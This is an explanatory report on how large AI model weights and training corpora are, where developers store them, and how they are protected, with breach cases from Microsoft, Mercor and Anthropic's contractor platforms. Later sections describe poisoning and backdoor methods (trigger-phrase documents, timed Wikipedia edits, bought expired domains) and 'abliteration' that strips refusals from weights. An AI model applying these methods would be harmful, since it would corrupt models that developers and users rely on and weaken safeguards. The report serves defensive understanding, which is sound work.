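# Where AI Training Data and Model Weights Are Stored, and How Access to Them Is Secured

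## What are training data and model weights, and how large are they?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a set of files. The main file, which developers usually split into many pieces for convenience, holds the model's weights. Weights are numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. A much larger set of files holds the training data, which is the text, images and other material the model learned from.

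Training data and model weights both need protecting. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying its developer or being subject to the developer's rules or monitoring. The training data may contain private or copyrighted material, and anyone who tampers with it can change how the finished model behaves. How hard the files are to protect depends a good deal on physical facts, such as their size in bytes and how many machines need a copy.

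### From corpus to weights

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing nodes. A weight is the strength of one connection between nodes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Each weight, which engineers also call a parameter, is stored on disk as a number, such as 0.0173. A large model has a trillion or more weights.

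Training starts with data preparation. The developer gathers raw material, much of it from the web, filters it, removes duplicates and converts what remains into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, stored as a number. After that the training software repeats a short cycle, very many times:

1. It loads a batch of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token.
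2. It scores the prediction. The usual score, called the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
3. It calculates the gradient for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly.
4. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus the gradient times a small constant.

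The optimizer is the part of the software that carries out the last step. Adam, for years the standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to smooth and scale each change to the weight. These averages account for most of the size of the files that developers save during training.

This first stage, pre-training, lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then adjusts the same weights in shorter rounds, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. One project can therefore leave behind several full-size sets of weights, and the intermediate versions would be worth stealing too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company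 DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist versions of a base model for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to combine their skills.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. During inference, the weights do not change and the model does not need the corpus. This matters for security because a developer can keep the corpus in one place, or take it offline, once training ends, while the weights must be on every machine that runs the model for users. For a popular product, that is a great many machines.

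### Open and closed weights

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and outsiders send requests to the model through a website or programming interface and receive only the output. Anthropic's Claude models are closed-weight, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is open-weight. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks Kimi K3 behind the strongest closed models of that summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models in the comparison.

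A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict what people do with them, so an "open-weight" model is not necessarily "open source". The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's licence requires companies to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars a year. He credits Moonshot with not calling the model open source.

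OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally publish parameter counts for their leading models, so any estimate of the size of a closed model's weights has to rely on open-weight models, whose sizes are public.

### A worked example

This section uses the example of a model with 1 trillion parameters and a training corpus of 30 trillion tokens. These round figures are realistic. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives about 1 trillion parameters for the model that the French company Mistral made downloadable in October 2026, and DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. A byte is eight bits, a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

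| File | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits each | 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 0.5 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Resumable checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB |
| Corpus, as tokens | 30 trillion × 4 bytes | 120 TB |
| Raw material behind the corpus | no fixed ratio | hundreds of PB |

The two rows for weights describe the same model at different levels of precision. Developers commonly train with 2 bytes per weight and can then round each weight to 4 bits, a step known as quantization. Careful quantization usually reduces the model's quality only slightly, so the smaller version would probably be enough for a thief.

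A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state during training, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. It is much larger than the weights alone because resuming takes more than the weights. The 14 bytes per parameter break down as follows:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself.
- 4 bytes for a high-precision copy of it. In the 2-byte format that most developers use, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so if a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.0001, rounding wipes the change out. The optimizer applies its steps to the precise copy instead.
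- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages, at 4 bytes each.

This sum is a convention, and real checkpoints vary. Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputer storage, uses a rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, which would make the example 16 TB. Saving the 2-byte gradient as well would account for the difference. DeepSeek trained its V4 models with a newer optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, so the same accounting gives about 10 bytes per parameter. These differences don't change the order of magnitude, and neither does the number of chips in the training run, because the chips hold many identical copies of the model and the software needs to save only one.

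The corpus figure is based on 4 bytes per token. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, too few for the vocabulary of 160,000 listed in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's public description page for the model, so programmers normally use the next standard size, 4 bytes. A typical token of English text is also about four characters long, so the corpus takes up roughly the same space as it would as plain text. Lockwood's *LLM training without a parallel file system* gives a similar ratio for Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose 15.6 trillion training tokens take up about 60 TB. Training uses little data relative to the amount of computation. Meta's run used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, which works out at 3.75 GB of text per GPU for the whole run, less than a film on a DVD.

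Lockwood estimates that the raw data for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, amounts to hundreds or even thousands of petabytes, and that preparation shrinks it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Only the top of that range fits the example, since 120 PB divided by 1,000 is 120 TB. A tenfold cut would leave tens of petabytes, far more than any text corpus on record, so the lower factors presumably apply to images and video. These are one engineer's estimates, and no developer of a closed frontier model has published an inventory to check them against.

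The weights of Kimi K3 are a 1.56 TB download, according to Willison. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB at the 4 bits per weight Moonshot uses to distribute it. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 TB in total. The remaining 70 GB or so is probably from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. The larger of DeepSeek's V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 0.8 TB at 4 bits each. The actual file must be somewhat bigger because DeepSeek stores only part of the model at 4 bits.

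### The most valuable file is one of the smallest

In the example, the weights take up a sixtieth as much space as the corpus at 16 bits, and less than a two-hundredth at 4 bits. Yet they are the product of the whole development process, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who took the corpus would still have to pay for most of that, starting with the chips, while one who took the weights would need only enough hardware for inference. Mistral's published instructions for its trillion-parameter model show it running on eight GPUs, which is one ordinary AI server.

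The example's weights at full precision would fit on a 4 TB drive sold for home computers, and the 14 TB checkpoint fits on a single large hard drive. Closed frontier models may well be bigger than any open one, but a model ten times the size of the example would still need only 20 TB, which a handful of drives could hold. The weights' physical size therefore gives them almost no protection. Copying them out over a network takes longer than carrying off a drive, and some defences rely on that delay.

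Developers keep these files in four main kinds of storage:

- **Memory** is the fast, temporary storage next to a processor, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Chips can calculate only with what is in memory, so the weights must be there whenever the model runs.
- **Solid-state drives** keep data on flash chips without power. They are slower than memory, and servers for AI work have a lot of them: Lockwood cites 30 TB in a standard eight-GPU machine from Nvidia, so one server could store the example's weights fifteen times over and four could store its whole corpus.
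- **Object storage** keeps whole files under unique names across many machines and serves them over a network, as Amazon's S3 service does. It suits files that a program writes once and afterwards reads from start to finish.
- **A parallel file system** spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Engineers developed such systems for scientific supercomputers, largely to save checkpoints quickly.

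### What it means to secure a file

Security engineers distinguish three properties that a protected file should have. Confidentiality means only authorised people and programs can read it. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authorisation. Availability means authorised users can access it when they need to.

Copying a closed model's weights without permission violates confidentiality. The developer can't undo it, since the original is still in place and the copy can be copied again. Inserting false documents into a training corpus violates integrity, as does editing the weights so that the model misbehaves on a secret cue. Deleting the checkpoints of an unfinished training run violates availability.

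A developer that publishes its weights gives up their confidentiality, but their integrity still matters to everyone who downloads them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a modification of the weights that stops a model from refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that word. Most of those uploaders disclose the change, but a malicious one would not, so careful users check that a downloaded file matches the one the developer released. Someone who stole a model's weights could likewise edit them or train the model further to remove its refusals.

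The main tool for confidentiality is encryption, which scrambles data so that it is unreadable without a secret key. Engineers distinguish three states in which data can be encrypted. Encryption at rest protects files on a drive, so someone who steals the drive can't read them. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, so someone who intercepts it can't read it. These two are mature and take little computing power, and most cloud services apply them by default.

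Data is harder to keep encrypted while a program is using it than in storage or in transit. To answer a question, the chip has to multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and ordinary chips can do that only with decrypted weights. The server must therefore fetch the key, decrypt the weights and hold them in readable form in memory. For a commercial model, this happens around the clock on every machine that serves it. An intruder or administrator with full control of such a machine can in principle read the weights from memory. Encryption on the drive and the network doesn't prevent this, because the server has already decrypted the weights.

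Large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, but operators normally keep all of them loaded, spread across the memory of many chips. Kimi K3, for example, consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. The next token may need a different 16, so all of them need to be available. Confidential computing, which relies on hardware that keeps memory unreadable even to the machine's owner, is the main attempt to protect weights while they are in memory.

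## Where is training data stored?

Training data is stored in several places before it reaches the GPUs. Developers usually keep the raw data in object storage. A large cluster of CPUs cleans it and converts it to tokens, and the developer then copies the token files to drives in or near the GPU servers. The dataset is much smaller by the end of this process, but more copies of it exist.

| Stage | Volume | Usual storage |
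|---|---|---|
| Raw archive | hundreds to thousands of PB | object storage, plus a separate index |
| Cleaned text | slightly more than the token files | object storage |
| Token files | 60 TB for Llama 3 405B, 120 TB for a 30-trillion-token corpus | object storage or a parallel file system |
| Working copies | up to about 30 TB per eight-GPU server | local solid-state drives |
| One training batch | about 64 MB for Llama 3 405B | memory |

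### From web page to token file

Collection starts with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages. Lockwood explains that thousands of virtual machines can do this independently, and that spreading them around the world can help. Each machine packs its pages into large container files and adds an entry for each page to a separate index database. The entry records the page's address, the date, and the container and byte position where the page starts. Using containers is more complicated than saving each page as its own file, but it avoids having to open hundreds of billions of tiny files to read through the archive once.

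Object storage suits these containers because nobody edits a page after the crawler has saved it. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024) describes how customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can upload up to 50,000 blocks of up to 4 GB each, in any order, and then join them into one object. A single object can therefore hold about 200 TB, more than a whole 30-trillion-token corpus.

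Lockwood puts the January 2026 release of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, at about 440 TB uncompressed. A developer with hundreds of petabytes has at least 200 times as much. OpenAI's storage on Azure has reached exabyte scale (an exabyte is 1,000 PB), according to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), but this includes checkpoints and user content, so the share that is raw training data is unknown. Reading an exabyte once at the 10 terabits per second Microsoft cites would take about nine days, which is a good reason to clean the data close to where it is stored.

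Meta gives one of the more detailed accounts of cleaning in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

1. Software extracts the text from each page's code and drops websites with adult content or a lot of personal information.
2. It removes duplicates. For each address it keeps only the latest version. It then finds near-identical documents with MinHash, a method that gives each document a short numerical fingerprint, so that similar documents get similar fingerprints. Finally it deletes any line that appears more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. Meta found that this last rule also deleted some good text but still improved the model.
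3. It filters for quality. Llama 2, the previous model, judged a sample of pages, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those judgements cheaply enough to score the rest.

Most of this work is easy to split across machines, each of which reads a few hundred megabytes, processes them in memory and writes the result back. Removing duplicates is harder to split because it requires comparing documents across the whole collection, so developers tend to do it in one place. They have little reason to use GPUs for any of this work. Lockwood notes that an eight-GPU server on Azure costs about 22 times as much as a general-purpose one but doesn't process text 22 times faster. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) explains that IBM cleans its data in the cloud and sends only tokens to its training cluster.

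Lockwood estimates that turning raw material into tokens shrinks the data 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The documented cases for text fall towards the lower end. He cites a 67-fold reduction for WanJuan-CC, a dataset made from Common Crawl. At that ratio, the January 2026 crawl would yield about 6.5 TB, or 1.6 trillion tokens. A 30-trillion-token corpus would therefore need many crawls and probably other sources.

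The last preparation step replaces the text with token numbers and joins documents into long sequences. DeepSeek packs documents from different sources into the same sequence so that it cuts fewer of them short, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The software then writes the sequences to many files, called shards, which different machines can read at the same time.

During training, a program on each server called the data loader fetches the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one. Lockwood recommends copying the token files to the servers' own drives beforehand. The drives in a cluster of 2,000 servers can together hold hundreds of copies of Llama 3's tokens. According to Microsoft, OpenAI puts only the first data on the GPU servers and fetches more from object storage as training goes on.

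### How fast does a training run read?

The read rate is the number of tokens the run processes per second times the bytes per token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. (For models that use only some of their weights at a time, only those count.) Meta reports that 16,384 GPUs each performed about 400 trillion operations per second on Llama 3's 405 billion parameters:

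- Tokens per second: (16,384 × 400 trillion) ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 2.7 million
- Read rate: 2.7 million × 4 bytes ≈ 11 MB per second

A 100-megabit-per-second home broadband connection carries 12.5 MB per second, so in principle it could have supplied all 16,384 GPUs with training data. At this speed the full 15.6 trillion tokens would take 67 days, which suggests that the 54 days in Lockwood's calculation cover only part of the run. Using 54 days gives 13 MB per second, so the difference hardly matters.

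Real systems can need more than this. Meta split each copy of the model across 128 GPUs, all working on the same text. If every GPU fetched that text separately, the rate would be 1.4 GB per second. A cluster 100 times as fast would need 1.1 GB per second without duplicate reads and about 140 GB per second with them. The higher rate would require a serious storage system, but a sensible loader avoids most of the duplication by reading each batch once and passing it to the other GPUs. Repeating the corpus doesn't change the rate, since the GPUs still process the same number of tokens per second.

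### Do developers need a parallel file system?

Lockwood, then working on AI supercomputers at Microsoft, argued in early 2025 that language-model training doesn't need a parallel file system. His argument holds up on bandwidth, at least for text. Even *Storage in the era of large-scale AI computing* (Mishra, 2024), which stresses how demanding AI is on storage, estimates 800 TB of data for a trillion-parameter model, or about 150 MB per second when spread over 60 days.

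Delays are a bigger problem than bandwidth. The GPUs synchronise after each step, so one slow read can hold up thousands of them. Meta (2026) still lists storage among the main causes of idle GPUs. Lockwood proposes reading data from the local drives, so that it doesn't have to cross a shared network to reach the GPU.

Ramakalanjiyam and Kaynar (2024) argue the opposite in *AI Storage*. They work for Celestica and Dell, which both sell storage hardware. They point out that most training used file storage at the time, that common training software expects files, and that object storage responds too slowly and unpredictably to feed GPUs directly. Yet their diagram shows data moving from object storage to a faster tier that can consist of local drives, which is close to what Lockwood proposes. They also cite a Meta finding that GPUs spent 56% of their cycles waiting for data, but it came from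 recommendation models, which choose what to show users and read far more data per calculation than language models do.

Images and video weaken Lockwood's argument more. Photographs in MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned images, average 159 KB, according to *FFSlim* (2026). A model that cuts a typical 640-by-480-pixel photo into 14-by-14-pixel patches gets about 1,570 tokens from it, or roughly 100 bytes per token where text needs 4. At Llama 3's speed, that would mean about 270 MB per second. A drive can manage this easily, but someone also has to decide when to decode the images:

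- ByteDance decodes them during training, because storing the decoded form can take up to 200 times as much space. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Data*, describe the cost: audio takes 300 times as much processing per token as text, so the loader can become the bottleneck even when storage is fast.
- The developers of the Kandinsky image and video models encoded everything once, in advance, into a compact numerical form. They packed the results into large archives because their storage allowed only about a thousand simultaneous connections.

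Neither solution requires a parallel file system. ByteDance loads data from Amazon S3 and similar systems, and *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) reports using object storage because shared file storage was too expensive for roughly 10 PB. *Uranus* (2026) describes a loader that requests only the part of a video it needs from object storage, reads slightly ahead and keeps recent pieces on a local drive.

Object storage handles small files less efficiently because every request has a fixed delay. Packing the files into large objects beforehand solves this for a corpus that won't change, but it is less convenient for researchers who keep changing the mix of data or want to pick samples at random.

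That is why file systems make the most sense on shared research clusters, where hundreds of people run different programs and expect to find their files in ordinary folders. The Portuguese-language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) were trained on such a cluster, which had 5.6 PB of storage on the parallel file system Lustre. Lockwood doesn't want to take file systems away from people who rely on them. Commercial clusters often have both kinds of storage. Lynn's *Demystifying Data Flows through typical LLM training* (2025) describes one with 9,216 GPUs that has 35.4 PB of local drives, 10.2 PB of fast shared storage beside the GPUs, and a 6.1 PB staging area in another building.

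### Two systems: Tectonic and 3FS

Meta built Tectonic to replace several specialised storage systems. Facebook's *Tectonic file system* explains that each cluster can grow to exabytes and serve a whole data centre. Tectonic originally kept training data on hard disks, but Zhao, Pan and colleagues found that these delivered too little data for the electricity they used, and Meta added flash storage. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used 7,500 servers with solid-state drives, which held 240 PB and could deliver 2 TB per second continuously, with peaks of 7 TB per second. The capacity was 4,000 times the space the tokens took up, and the speed was nearly 200,000 times the read rate calculated above, so Meta can't have made the system this large in order to read text. Meta says bursts of checkpoint writing are a major challenge for the system.

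In July 2026 Meta reported that it was gradually moving training from Tectonic's file interface to object storage built on the same foundation, and that the rest of the industry was doing the same. Ramakalanjiyam and Kaynar's complaint was fair for Meta's old object store, which was too slow for training. Finding a single object took several lookups, sometimes in other regions, which could add up to hundreds of milliseconds. Meta rebuilt the store, combining the lookups into one database and letting GPU servers read directly from the storage servers. It also installed a flash-based version in every region where it trains AI. Spare memory on the GPU servers now handles about 80% of requests.

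The change also affects how many copies exist. Meta's researchers normally copy a snapshot of their dataset to the region where they plan to train, which can take hours, and copy a new one each time they revise the data. With the newer method, the permanent copy stays on hard disks. The system copies pieces of it as the training job needs them and deletes those temporary copies after a set time. Meta still uses both methods.

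*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes 3FS, DeepSeek's parallel file system, which runs on 180 storage servers with 2,880 solid-state drives. The drives can hold a little over 20 PB of data, not counting the second copy the system keeps of everything, and have reached a combined read speed of 8 TB per second. 3FS splits files into chunks and stores the copies of each chunk on different drives. A write has to reach every copy, but a read can use any of them, so reads are spread across all the drives. Thousands of drives sending data to the same server at once can clog its network connection, so each storage server sends a request and waits for approval before it sends data. This makes individual reads slower but keeps the total rate high.

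3FS lets a training program pick samples at random from anywhere in the corpus, so DeepSeek doesn't need to shuffle the data or load it in advance. Text training alone wouldn't justify 8 TB per second. DeepSeek also uses 3FS to save checkpoints every five minutes and to store reusable computations from users' earlier prompts. It has since made the code public, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek releases powerful new parallel file system*. DeepSeek's account of the V4 corpus describes its contents but doesn't identify the system that stored it.

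### Data that does not come from the web

Some of the data that developers value most comes from elsewhere. Developers rarely disclose where they store it, so much of what follows is inference from how they get it.

**Licensed archives** are stored by at least two companies, since the publisher keeps its originals and the AI developer receives a copy. The developer's copy probably goes through the same storage steps as crawled pages. Microsoft says OpenAI takes in raw data from public and private sources and stores it in Azure's object storage.

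**User conversations** are first stored in the systems that run the product. OpenAI also keeps user content in Azure's object storage, though it doesn't necessarily train on all of it. Developers normally copy the conversations they select for training into a filtered dataset, so deleting the original may not delete the copy. *How Meta Scaled AI Training Storage via Data Normalization* (Masti and Liu, 2026) describes far more duplication in Meta's recommendation systems, which stored a user's details again for every recommendation and could store the details of very popular content more than a million times.

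**Human feedback** consists of model answers that people write or rate. Developers buy much of it from outside vendors, who may keep copies on their own servers. The files are small. A million comparisons between pairs of 1,000-token answers would take up about 8 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

**Model-generated data**, such as rewritten documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks, can go straight from the developer's GPUs to its own storage without any outside company handling it. DeepSeek added agent data partway through V4's training to improve the model's coding. If a developer generates data with another company's model, that company's servers also process the text and may log it.

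**Reinforcement-learning environments** are closer to software than to documents. Each one combines a task, a setting such as a code project or a mock website, and a program that scores the result. Developers typically keep the code in a repository and package the setting so they can copy it to all the machines that run the task, which may number in the thousands. If an outside vendor built the environment, it usually has its own copy, including the scoring program. Training produces records of the model's attempts, which the developer may save as further training data.

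OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the size of their training corpora, a full list of sources, how many copies they keep and where, how long they keep the raw archive, or which vendors hold parts of it. Much of what is public about OpenAI's storage comes from Microsoft, which sells that storage. Developers of open-weight models can disclose just as little. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model in July 2026 after training it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the model's training-data documentation.

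## How is training data protected, and how has it leaked?

Developers protect training data with access rules, encryption, logs, and checks for tampering, as they do other company files. These tools protect a corpus less well than they protect model weights, mainly because more people and programs have to open it, including researchers, crawlers, cleaning software, and data loaders. Much of the data comes from websites the developer doesn't control, so an attacker can add material to the corpus without breaking into any system. The developer also can't control any copies that outside vendors keep.

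A large part of any corpus isn't secret, since anyone can download Common Crawl. A thief would probably be more interested in what competitors can't collect, such as expert-written answers, users' conversations, and the rules a developer uses to filter and mix its sources. Tampering is a risk for the public parts too.

### The usual protections

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *AI Data Security*, which lists ten practices for protecting AI data. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, so it doesn't describe what frontier developers do. Most of the protections below come from it.

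| Protection | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role | staff and programs opening data their work doesn't require | anyone using an authorised person's stolen password or key |
| Encryption | reading a stolen drive or intercepted traffic | any request that the storage system accepts as authorised |
| Access logs | nothing directly, but they help investigators work out who copied or changed a file | actions that nobody logged, and logs that nobody reads |
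| Hashes | unnoticed changes to a file after someone recorded its hash | data that was bad from the start |
| Digital signatures | a forger replacing both a file and its hash | a careless or hostile person with signing rights |
| Provenance records | losing track of where bad data came from | a bad source that nobody suspects |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code using a modern method. The developer records the hash when a file arrives and recalculates it before training to check that the file hasn't changed. This takes little computing power, since a single processor core working at 1 GB per second could hash the 120 TB example corpus in about 33 hours.

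An intruder who can change the file may also be able to change the recorded hash, so the agencies also recommend digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from that signer. The agencies advise that each person who revises a dataset sign the new version. They also recommend a provenance database that records where each item came from and every later change. Software can add entries to this database but not edit old ones. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing everything.

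They also suggest replacing personal details with realistic fakes before training, so that a leak does less harm.

### The 38 TB that Microsoft exposed

In June 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 TB of private files to the public. The researchers had posted a link on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that people could download image-recognition models from Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* traces the leak to the link's shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed code that gives access to anyone who has it. A token's creator can limit it to one file, to reading only, and to a short period. This one covered the whole storage account, let visitors change and delete files, and was valid until October 2051.

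The most sensitive files were backups of two employees' computers, which were unrelated to training and contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The first version of the link went up in July 2020, so the account was open for almost three years. Microsoft (2023) cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it and said no customer data had been exposed. Neither company reported any sign that an attacker had used the link. An attacker with the link could have replaced the models with tampered versions, which other researchers would then have downloaded from Microsoft's page.

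A Microsoft scanner that looked for such links had found this one, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Azure had no record of the token, because the user's own computer creates tokens of this type. The account would have looked private to an administrator. Cancelling one token means replacing the account key that signed it, which disables every other token signed with that key.

Microsoft now advises customers to make each link cover as few files as possible, set it to expire within an hour, and log its use. Wiz, which sells cloud security software, recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares publicly. A separate account would probably have helped most here, since even a badly configured link would then have exposed only public files.

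### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026 it was caught up in a supply-chain attack, in which criminals tamper with software that many companies install. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) sets out the first three steps:

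1. On 19 March a criminal group, TeamPCP, used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws.
2. The system that builds LiteLLM, a free tool for sending requests to different AI models, installed Trivy automatically. The attackers could then steal the codes that LiteLLM's developers use to publish new versions.
3. On 24 March the group published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them.
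4. Lapsus$, an extortion group, later said it had taken Mercor's data. It hasn't been established publicly how it got in, though keys stolen through LiteLLM are the obvious explanation.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, reported in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of what the attack had collected and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Many of the files contain working secrets but nothing that identifies their owner, so some companies may not know they need to change their keys.

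Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026), but the 4 TB figure comes from Lapsus$. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) lists 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and about 3 TB of recorded interviews and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor has since acknowledged in a website notice that the attack compromised sensitive personal data, according to *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (Teiss).

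It is much less clear whether the thieves got any developer's training data. The breakdown has no category for customers' datasets. AI companies seem to have worried more that the files would reveal their methods, such as how they choose data and what instructions they give the people who label it. Several competing AI companies used Mercor, so one breach could have exposed all their methods.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, whose claims it said it strongly disputed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Among other things, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor used recorded job interviews to train AI models, which would make some of the stolen recordings training data. The commercial damage looks limited. By July, Mercor was discussing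 a valuation of 20 billion dollars, twice the previous figure, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

Lenta.ru's *Хакерская группировка Lapsus$ объявила о самороспуске* quotes a farewell message in which a member of Lapsus$ claimed that Mercor had stored the data unencrypted and that the group had sold it to Chinese companies. Both claims are unconfirmed. Encrypting the drives might not have helped much, because a storage system normally decrypts files for anyone who presents a valid key. The tampered LiteLLM was collecting keys.

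### Contractors with access to Anthropic's models

People who rate a model's answers usually need to use the model. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic disclosed the case in a risk report that August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it.

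The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. An API key gives access to a model's answers, not its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the access also ran through the vendors' environment, not the interface that paying customers use.

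Anthropic found a longer-lasting problem on the same kind of platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used its models there without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic now thinks that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to review the stored transcripts. It found no clearly concerning misuse. Its previous risk report, in February, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

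A hostile contractor could presumably also have tampered with the data by submitting bad answers or ratings. Human feedback, unlike web data, is at least small enough for a developer to check much of it.

### Poisoned data

Poisoning means adding material to a training corpus to change how the finished model behaves. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because testers don't know the trigger.

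Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures there. The NSA and its partners cite research from 2023 in which about $1,000 often bought control of enough addresses to poison a dataset, and in one case $60 was enough. The list's compilers can prevent this attack by recording a hash of each picture, so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match.

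Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at predictable times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the edit even if volunteers correct the page soon afterwards. The same research estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them.

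Neither solution works for pages that a developer crawls from the open web. No trusted original exists to compare them with, and legitimate websites change all the time. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. That seems hard to apply to text, since a useful essay may appear on only one site. The agencies also advise organisations that can't check web data properly to avoid it for now, which isn't realistic for a company training a frontier model.

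In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to add to a model's training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random text, to make the models produce gibberish whenever they saw the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

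After this experiment, adding clean data to outnumber the poison looks like a weak defence, though the agencies' advice, published five months earlier, includes it. Before the experiment, it was natural to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, interpret the result as suggesting that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models picked up bad behaviour from poisoned data faster.

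"Any size" is broader than what the experiment tested. This report's trillion-parameter example has about 77 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model something more useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code on cue. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker's pages would first have to get through the filters for duplicates and quality, which might well remove random text.

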